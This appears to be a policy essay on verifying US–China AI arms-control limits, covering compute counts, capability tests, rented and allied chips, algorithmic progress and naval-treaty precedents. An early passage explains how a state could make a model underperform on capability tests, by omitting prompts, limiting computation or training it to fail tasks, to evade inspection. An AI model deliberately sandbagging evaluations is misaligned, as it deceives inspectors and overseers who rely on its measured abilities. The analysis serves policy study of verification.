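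Smaller testing choices also change results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths unless it used the developer's recommended prompt. Two reports in July gave the same model 21% and 24% on one cyber test.

Capability tests also stop being useful as models improve. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later Epoch declared the set saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by QbitAI, a Chinese news site. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, so the earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. The Washington naval treaty, by contrast, kept its unit of measurement for fourteen years. A treaty written in test scores would constantly need new tests. The choice of tests can change the measured lag from two months to eight, so every replacement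 would reopen the argument over who was ahead.

AI developers currently want high test scores. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an industry newsletter article, says many companies buy training data for the tests where they trail. Under a capability cap, a state near the limit would instead have reason to underperform on purpose.

A developer could easily make a model underperform by leaving out a helpful prompt, allowing it less computation, or training it to fail certain tasks. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because the model's developer, Z.ai, had published the weights. For closed models, inspectors would need the developer's cooperation. CAISI measured the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off because the public versions refuse some requests, which an inspector could mistake for a lack of ability.

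A high score on a well-run test shows that a model can do the task, provided that it did not cheat, but a low score may only mean that the tester did not find the right method. Inspectors could therefore use tests to catch a state exceeding a capability limit, but could hardly use them to confirm that a state was keeping to it.

Even without cheating, a test score may be a poor measure of power if the abilities that matter arrive late. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of AI models on 41 known software flaws. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target. Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model the testers had assessed in this field, managed none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American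 models, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A lag of a few months could therefore separate a state that can carry out a serious attack from one that usually can't.

### Having a model and using it widely

Even if both countries had the same model, the one with more chips could run more copies of it, which RAND compares to having more employees. No test score measures this difference, but a count of installed chips gives a rough idea of it.

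China's cheaper models might offset some of the American advantage. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If prices reflected compute use, China could run far more AI per chip than the ratio suggests. But The Straits Times describes a price war among Chinese companies, so prices may not reflect costs well. China's price advantage also seems much smaller when V4 Pro is compared with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

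Wide use also depends on things that neither family measures. Chan describes China as running several races at once and giving adoption and robotics as much attention as the best model. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people abroad run them on their own chips. China might also use its manufacturing to put a decent model into more drones and robots than the United States could build. On the other hand, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate. Much of the rest runs ordinary services such as web search, but a government might redirect some of it in an emergency.

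### Which measure suits which agreement

| Agreement | Most workable unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on any single model | Training compute, including post-training | Better methods make stronger models possible under the same cap |
| Parity ratio | Installed compute in H100-equivalents | Without inspections, estimates of China's total vary nearly twofold |
| Freeze on capacity | New chips leaving factories, with power use as a check | It leaves unknown existing stocks in place |
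| Duty to report or consult | Results on agreed capability tests | A low score proves little |
| Cap on capability | None that inspectors could rely on | States could underperform on purpose |

A cap on training compute is the simplest to write because it applies the same number to both sides, and no one has to decide who is ahead. But it depends on access to developers' records, since Epoch has no estimate of training compute for many of the leading American models of 2025.

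A parity ratio would require much better information than outsiders have. If China's chip stock is uncertain by a factor of nearly two, they cannot tell a ratio of 2 to 1 from one of 3 to 1, so the two governments would have to exchange inventories and inspect sites before the ratio meant much. The governments would also dispute how to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A freeze on capacity is less demanding, because the parties need to detect additions but don't have to agree on totals first. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could watch production, and chips already hidden would matter less each year as they wore out. But a freeze on the number of chips would let owners replace old ones with faster ones, so the parties would have to count replacements by performance.

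Capability tests would work best as triggers. For example, two governments might agree that if any model passes a specified test of its ability to carry out cyber attacks, its developer must report it and the governments must talk. A state could still hide a model, but it would have less reason to do so than under a limit that forced it to stop. Tests could also show that a compute cap had become too loose, if stronger models began to appear under it.

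The choice of unit would also decide what each side gave up. A freeze on installed compute would lock in a US lead of around ten to one, while a freeze on capabilities would lock in a lead of only several months. China should therefore prefer to freeze capabilities, and the United States to freeze compute. But the United States could keep adding chips under a freeze on capabilities alone, so China would probably ask for limits on both.

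## Whose compute counts: allies, third countries and rented chips

Any limit on installed compute would need a rule for which country each chip counts towards. A chip can sit in a Malaysian data centre, belong to an American company and run a Chinese company's model. Negotiators could assign it by location, owner, user or alliance, and each method would give a different ratio.

### Four ways to count the same chips

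Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute. Of these, 70 are in the United States. American firms own another 10 in other countries and rent 3 of those units to Chinese firms. American allies own 10, and the last 10 are in China, where Chinese firms own and use them.

| Rule | American side | Chinese side | Ratio | China's allowance if the agreed ratio is 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 70 | 10 | 7.0 | 35 |
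| Ownership | 80 | 10 | 8.0 | 40 |
| User | 77 | 13 | 5.9 | 38.5 |
| Alliance | 90 | 10 | 9.0 | 45 |

The figures in the last column hold if the American side keeps what it has. The highest and lowest allowances differ by 10 units, which is as much as China has at home in this example.

Each government would prefer to keep its own count low and its rival's high. The United States could count only the chips on its own soil but every chip that Chinese firms use, for a ratio of 5.4. China could add the allies' chips to the American total and leave rented chips out of its own, for a ratio of 9. American preferences might change during the talks. If negotiators based the ratio on existing strength, as Hughes did with battleships, the United States would want its lead to look as large as possible until the ratio was fixed, and would then want its own stock to look small.

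Real figures are patchy, but they suggest differences of about this size. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented overseas capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In the example, rented chips make up 3 of 13 units, or 23%. If that share rose to a third, Chinese firms would rent 5 units on top of their 10 at home, and the ratio by user would fall to 5.

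*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in early 2025 that more than 50% of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States, and more than 75% was in the United States and 18 close partners combined. If China's share was about 11%, as Europe 2031 estimates, the United States had at least 4.5 times as much capacity as China by location, or 6.8 times with those partners included. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different dates. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which suggests that counting by location leaves out a lot of American-owned capacity.

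### How earlier treaties counted allies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted the whole British Empire as one of its five parties. Delegates signed separately for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and India, but their ships all counted against Britain's allowance. The treaty listed Australia's only battlecruiser, which the Australian government had paid for, among the British ships to be scrapped, and the Australian navy sank it off Sydney in 1924. Counting the empire as one party was reasonable because the dominions' ships had fought under British command in the First World War.

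Britain's alliance with Japan was a harder case. Together the two countries would have had 840,000 tons of capital ships to America's 525,000, so the diplomats at Washington replaced the alliance with a looser promise among four powers to consult each other about the Pacific.

In August 1914, Britain seized two battleships that its shipyards were building for the Ottoman Empire. The 1922 naval treaty forbade its members from seizing ships in this way in wartime, and from selling or giving their own warships to foreign navies. The seizure is a good argument for counting chips by location, since a government can take control of a data centre on its territory whoever owns the chips.

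In the 1972 talks on long-range missiles, the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French submarines with American ones. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said on 17 May that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers between them. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies built more than that, he added, the Soviet Union would have the right to add submarines too.

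The American delegation rejected the statement, and the agreement set no limit on allied forces. Adding the 144 launchers to the American total would have cut the Soviet advantage in launchers from 38% to 27%. The Soviet Union could accept the omission partly because the allied forces were small. In the example, the allies have as many chips as China, so Beijing would have a stronger reason to insist on counting them.

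The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted weapons by alliance. It set equal limits for the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, including 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft per alliance between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. No single country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total.

Moscow tested both parts of this rule. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that they no longer counted, though it gave way on this in 1991. An agreement that counted AI chips by location or owner would encourage countries to make similar moves, and changing the registered owner of a data centre is much easier than moving a tank division.

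The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, a year before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took effect. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and its successor states agreed in May 1992 on how to divide its allowance. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their weapons still counted towards the eastern limit, because the treaty listed the members of each group by name. A revised treaty would have replaced the group limits with national ones, but NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023.

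An AI agreement that counted compute by alliance would be just as exposed to countries changing sides. If allies holding 5 of the 10 allied units became neutral, the ratio in the example would fall from 9 to 8.5. If they joined China, it would fall to 5.7. An agreement between blocs would therefore be safer if it also set an allowance for each country, which the country could take with it if it left its bloc.

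### The American attempt to count by owner and place

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is the most detailed published scheme for counting AI chips by owner and location, though it was a national regulation and did not limit total American compute.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The remaining 150 or so faced national caps of roughly 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double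 its cap by aligning its export controls with America's.

Cloud companies based in the top group could build beyond those caps if BIS approved them and they kept to set shares. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, list them:

- at least 75% of a company's AI compute had to stay in the top group of countries, so no more than 25% could go to the middle group;
- no more than 7% could go to any one country in the middle group;
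- American companies had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

The shares applied to the combined holdings of a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid them by setting up a foreign subsidiary. In the example, American firms own 80 units. They would have had to keep 40 at home, and could have put 20 in partner countries and 20 in the middle group, with at most 5.6 in any one middle-group country. Using every allowance would have cut the ratio by location from 7 to 4 and left the ratio by ownership at 8.

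BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips belonging to an approved company would count towards that company's allowance instead of the host country's, so that no chip was counted twice. BIS made the chips' owner responsible for applying, even though one firm might own the building, another guard it and a third use the computing power. The rule's text, archived in the online AI policy collection AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also required companies buying under the main exemption for partner countries to promise not to rent the chips to customers outside those countries for training the most advanced models.

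The rule's list of trusted countries left out some American allies. Poland and the Baltic states belong to NATO, but the rule put them in the middle group, and CSIS expected them to resent it bitterly. Goujon and colleagues pointed out that the list also divided the European Union's single market. China would probably count all the allies on the American side, including those left off the list.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS never enforced the shares, so nobody knows how accurately companies would have reported them.

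### Rented chips

After the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese firms could not buy the best chips but appeared free to rent them abroad. CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, as part of a boom in Chinese leasing in Malaysia.

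A US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop Chinese firms from getting round the chip controls by renting chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives that amount as about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold, and the rule applies even if the Chinese firm rents through an intermediary.

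The threshold greatly affects what officials count. BIS says an older rule already covered renting. That rule applied when a restricted firm used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and rents 4,900 of them to a Chinese firm. A majority test would attribute none of the chips to China, while the new threshold would bring the site under control. A treaty that counted by user would attribute 4,900 to China.

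If the new rule ended all such renting and American firms used the chips themselves, the ratio by user in the example would rise from 5.9 to 8. Chinese firms would lose 23% of the compute they use, though no chip would change owner or location. The rule may achieve less, because it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. WilmerHale also doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that BIS has legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

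Whether a treaty should count rented chips as the owner's or the tenant's depends on what it is meant to limit. An owner can cut off a tenant in a crisis, so rented chips add little to the number of AI systems the tenant's government could run in a war. But a firm that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model after the lease ends. It would therefore make sense to count the chips in the owner's installed compute and the training runs in the tenant's training compute. Tenants change much more often than owners, so governments would need data centres' customer records to match training runs to tenants.

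### States outside the agreement

Many of these data centres are in countries that would have no part in a treaty between the United States and China. Suppose the 10 allied units in the example belonged instead to countries outside the treaty that sold capacity to whoever paid. The ratio by user would be 3.3 if Chinese firms rented all 10 and 6.7 if American firms did, without either side building or buying a chip.

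Earlier treaties restricted their own members to close this route. Under the ABM Treaty, neither superpower could transfer missile defences to other countries or deploy them outside its own territory. In SALT II, both promised not to get round the treaty's limits through other states. The United States and China could similarly agree to count any capacity their firms rent abroad. This would not need other countries' consent, but it would not limit what those countries built for themselves.

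The United States can influence other countries through its control of chip supply. The November rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain approved firms are exempt. China could reasonably argue that a country whose chip supply depends on American licences is not fully neutral, and that some of its computing capacity should count as American.

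Such pressure could also drive outsiders away. Brookings predicted in 2025 that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would look for chips that American rules could not reach and build closer technology ties with China. CSIS thought some might form their own group with modest but independent AI systems. Both were writing about the rule that Washington later dropped. CSIS also judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, so outsiders would probably need years to build a large independent supply, but a long treaty would have to allow for one of them catching up.

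Third countries' records might help the United States and China count rented compute. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If Malaysia shared those figures with both Washington and Beijing, neither would have to rely entirely on the other's estimate of what Chinese firms were renting there.

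## Whether algorithmic progress widens or erodes parity under a cap

Washington and Beijing could learn from data-centre records whose chips a company was using, but not how efficiently it was using them. As training methods improve, a fixed cap on compute allows more capable models, much as the freeze on missile launchers allowed more warheads once each missile could carry several. If training efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years will match one 243 times larger today. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, it will match one 100,000 times larger.

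Algorithmic progress makes a cap less effective at keeping dangerous systems from existing. It need not upset the balance between rivals, because two states whose methods improve equally fast stay level even as the cap constrains them less. Parity under a cap depends on the difference between the rivals' methods.

### How fast a cap loosens

Without a cap, the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 5 each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A cap would stop that growth but not the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 each year, partly because researchers hold different things constant.

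In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a contest in which volunteers race to train a small language model to a set accuracy on eight H100 chips. The rules fix the training data and limit the model's size, so entrants have to improve the model's design or the training procedure. Gundlach estimates the gain for models of this kind at about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Counting better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2 times.

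Other researchers ask only how much training compute a given ability takes. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which has become the standard reference, found a gain of about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023, counting pre-training alone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

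C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because Meta trained several sizes by one recipe within each generation. Among frontier models b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result is very sensitive to k, and using the k from a single Llama generation can give a factor anywhere from 4 to 20.

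MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing AI capability falls. Scher tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each score on an index of tests. It fell by a median factor of 16 per year, or about 60 on a weighted average. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers.

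The method is noisy: estimates from individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, but still forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year for one level of ability. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, was 10 times, with an interval of 2 to 50.

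The last column of the table uses the Safety Report's judgement that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed data | 1.6 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Gundlach | Same, with better data | 2.2 | 52 | 5.8 |
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training | 3 | 243 | 4.2 |
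| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6 | 7,800 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16 | 1 million | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up | 60 | 780 million | 1.1 |

The bottom rows are unreliable as five-year forecasts because catching up depends on having more capable models to catch up with, and under a cap those models would stop improving. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep running models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers could use those models' answers to train smaller, lawful ones, so progress in the first few years might look like catch-up. Once the capped models matched the old ones, progress would probably slow because developers would have no stronger models to train from.

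Ho and colleagues also estimated that, at constant compute, better methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year (with a wide range of 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 when compute also grows. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 units, so a cap that held compute constant would mean one such step about every two years instead of every year.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model. By the time a small developer can match last year's best model, the biggest spenders have usually built models with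 abilities that nobody else has yet.

For a treaty, the access effect matters mostly because of outsiders. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model that needs the full 10²⁴ FLOP today will need 10²² in two years. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could train it in about a week. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same reduction takes just over four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must monitor more compute over time or monitor a lot from the start.

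The performance effect keeps large investors ahead, but Pilz and colleagues describe how it can fade. If a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, the leader eventually stops improving and others catch up. Diminishing returns to compute have a similar effect. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects them to let "meek" models, trained on modest budgets, approach the performance of the best ones.

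As a rough estimate from the capability equation with k at 0.168, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units, or eight months of recent frontier progress. Estimates using the different Llama generations range from six to ten months. A tenfold difference in training compute could therefore account for all of China's average seven-month lag, even if both countries' methods were equally good.

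A cap on training compute would remove the leader's advantage in compute, so the leader would stay ahead only if its methods were better. They might be, because Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest investors to attract the best researchers and keep those researchers' findings to themselves.

A small lead in methods may also matter more in war than in business. Pilz and colleagues note that where value comes only from beating an opponent, a slight edge can bring disproportionately large rewards.

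### A model of the gap

The model below is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose two states both train at the cap, and the leader's methods get more out of each FLOP than the follower's. Let G be the natural logarithm of that ratio, so G is 0 when they are equal and ln 2 when the leader gets twice as much. Each state improves at its own rate, and the follower also picks up some of what the leader knows. If *d* is the rate at which methods spread, then each year G changes by

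(leader's rate − follower's rate) − *d*G.

When the gap is small the follower has little to copy, so the leader pulls away. As the gap grows there is more to copy, until copying cancels the leader's advantage. The gap then settles at

G = (leader's rate − follower's rate) / *d*.

Suppose the leader improves its own methods by a factor of 4 each year and the follower by a factor of 2. These are rates of ln 4 and ln 2, which differ by ln 2. If *d* is 1, the gap settles at a factor of 2. If *d* is 0.2, it settles at a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Starting from equality, that larger gap would reach a factor of about 9 after five years and 20 after ten.

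Once the gap has settled, the follower also improves fourfold a year, because copying makes up the difference. Over five years, both states would get about 1,000 times more from the same cap, while the ratio between them stayed the same. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a twofold gap is about a fifth of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and a 32-fold gap is slightly more than the whole step.

The gap can also be measured in time, as G divided by the leader's rate. It is six months when *d* is 1 and two and a half years when *d* is 0.2. Today's lag of about seven months would fit a *d* of roughly 0.9, but some of that lag comes from unequal compute, and the improvement rates are invented.

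AI that speeds up AI research would change the result. Suppose each unit of G adds an amount *s* to the difference between the two rates, because the state with better systems uses them to improve faster. The gap then settles at

G = (leader's rate − follower's rate) / (*d* − *s*),

and only if *d* is larger than *s*. With *d* at 1 and *s* at 0.5, the gap doubles from 2 to 4. If *s* reaches 1, it never settles. The size of the leader's head start then matters much less than whether its methods spread faster than its lead feeds on itself.

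### What would widen the gap

A leader with more chips can test more ideas, but this matters only if finding better methods takes a lot of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, suggests that finding the most important ones does. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extrapolation, a modern transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP.

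The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the gains the paper measures between 2017 and 2023. The other innovations tested gave a combined gain of less than 10 times, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be developers scaling up a few good ideas. But the paper extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiment and does not cover improvements in post-training.

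*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-dependent innovations, which help only at large scale, from those that help at every scale. Researchers also need scale to tell which ideas work. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

A cap would therefore slow some discoveries for both sides, because neither could lawfully run the large tests. The leader could still use its spare chips to run more small experiments, but those would be a less reliable guide to what works. Extra installed compute would thus be less valuable under a training cap than it is today, at least for human researchers.

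The advantage could be much larger if AI systems do the research, since the state with more chips can run more of them. Evidence that AI is already speeding up this work is growing but indirect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. A year later, the share was about 8%. That is a large change, but it comes from one project, and writing more code is not the same as finding better training methods.

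The size of the feedback depends partly on what Epoch AI calls the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, AI researchers could set off an accelerating loop without any extra chips. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho thinks many of them are biased downward by assuming that efficiency improves only threefold a year, and upward by crediting researchers with gains that came from scaling up compute. He leans against a runaway loop, mainly because he expects compute to be a bottleneck. A training cap would tighten that bottleneck, though he allows that better training data might get around it.

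In a separate Epoch AI report, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. If so, a state with ten times as many AI researchers would advance much less than ten times as fast. These arguments make a permanently widening gap less likely under a cap, but they come from models, and nobody has tested them with capable AI researchers.

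Secrecy lowers *d*, the other term in the equation. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then new methods spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs.

### What would narrow it

Open models and published research spread methods fastest, which may help explain why Epoch AI finds that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. That lag compares whole models, so it doesn't show how much open-model developers learned from published methods and how much they worked out themselves.

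A follower can also catch up by training on a rival's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A follower that distills the leader's best model can close most of a gap with very little compute. But distillation alone does not take the follower past its teacher, and it works only while the follower can query the leader's model. American moves against distillation would lower *d* as well as protect American companies.

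Staff who change employers take unpublished methods with them. Pilz and colleagues treat this as the main way methods spread between leading companies, but they give no figures. It probably works less well between the United States and China than between two companies in San Francisco, and even less well if governments start to treat researchers as security risks.

A follower's algorithmic progress can also speed up under pressure. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that American chip controls pushed Chinese researchers to get more from the chips they had, and that China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose earlier model V3 used 2.788 million H800 chip-hours in its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. One company's success does not show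 how fast the whole country's methods are improving, but it makes it risky to assume that the follower's rate is lower than the leader's. If it were higher, the gap under an equal cap would reverse.

A low cap on training would probably narrow the gap between the United States and China at first, because it would remove the advantage of larger training runs while methods still spread fairly quickly. The gap would be more likely to widen later, if automated research began to work well and both governments had by then closed the channels through which methods spread.

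### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on this research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A ban could help a lot even if some research continued, because cutting the yearly gain from 10-fold to 2.2-fold would reduce the five-year gain from 100,000-fold to about 50-fold.

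Checking compliance with such a ban would be much harder than counting chips, even with the interviews and whistleblowers that Scher and colleagues would rely on. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is also unlikely to open its classified research programmes, and without that access even a state that was complying could not prove it. But because few people can push the frontier forward, Barnett thinks a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would struggle to hide their absence.

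Small experiments are a harder problem. Entrants in Gundlach's contest use eight H100s, half of what MIRI's draft lets anyone own without monitoring, and they have kept finding improvements. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can do in about a second, the transformer was already 6 times as efficient as the older design. A secret team could find promising ideas on equipment that inspectors would never see. It would have more trouble learning which ideas still work in a large model, since many don't, so monitoring big data centres would help enforce the research ban. Researchers might still test a few ideas in lawful training runs just below the cap.

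A research ban could also widen the gap between rivals while slowing both of them down. Published papers, open models and staff moves keep *d* high, and a ban would suppress some of them directly. The next table applies the illustrative model to a ban that halves the two states' rates of improvement, from ln 4 and ln 2 to ln 2 and (ln 2)/2.

| Rules | Leader's own gain per year | Follower's own gain per year | *d* | Gap settles at | Leader's gain over five years |
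|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, open exchange | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| No ban, secrecy | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Ban, secrecy | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Ban, methods shared between the two | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 32 |

The ban does a lot to preserve the cap in both cases, but a ban with secrecy leaves a gap nearly three times as large as open exchange without a ban would. A state that obeyed the ban while its rival cheated would do worse. If the rival's secret team doubled the efficiency of its methods every year and nothing leaked, its methods would be 8 times as efficient as the obeying state's after three years, a lead worth more than half the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

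The bottom row would suit a follower best, but the leader would have to hand over methods that its companies regard as their most valuable secrets. The two governments would also have to keep those methods from everyone else, because any leaked method would let a country outside the agreement train a stronger model on unmonitored chips.

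## Limits that adjust: escalator clauses, falling thresholds and exit terms

A limit can stop making sense after states agree to it, because an outsider starts building or better methods make it too loose. If the treaty has no procedure for changing the limit, a dissatisfied member can only accept it or leave. The naval powers wrote such procedures into two treaties in the 1930s and used them under both.

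### The escalator clause of 1930

An *escalator clause* lets members exceed a limit, by a set procedure, when an outsider's build-up threatens them. The London Treaty of 1930 needed one because France and Italy had not accepted its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 21 (text in Papers Past) applied when a member thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. That member had to tell the other two members bound by the limits how much it would add and why, and could then go ahead. The others could make proportionate increases in the same class of ship. The article set no notice period and gave the other members no veto.

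Britain invoked the escalator clause on 15 July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its allowance of 150,000. In June, the United States and Japan had been disinclined to discuss the idea, according to a question in Hansard (1936). The United States then said it must "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 extra tons as well, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*. Japan kept 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*.

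Japan's total increase was slightly below the 28,000 tons that its share of destroyers would have allowed. But more than half of it was in submarines, which Britain had not increased, so Japan exceeded what Article 21 literally permitted. This left Japan with about 30% more submarine tonnage than the American limit, although the treaty had set the same limit for both countries. In total, Britain's worry about its neighbours led the three navies to add nearly 107,000 tons.

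No country left the treaty over this, and the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) pointed out that all three announcements followed from the clause and did not conflict with the treaty. In December Britain considered using the clause again, to keep five old cruisers, and the United States did not object. Hansard (1936) records that Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for the navy, cited the worsening international situation, which was a broader reason than Article 21 allowed, since it required shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty. The limits expired two weeks later, so there was little time to see whether the clause could hold the agreement together after an increase.

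### Guns and battleships after 1936

The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936 had two ways of adjusting its limits on battleships, one of them automatic. Guns could be no larger than 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any member of the 1922 treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Japan refused, so the limit rose without a vote. The United States had designed its next battleships so that it could switch to 16-inch guns, and it did. Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns and kept them.

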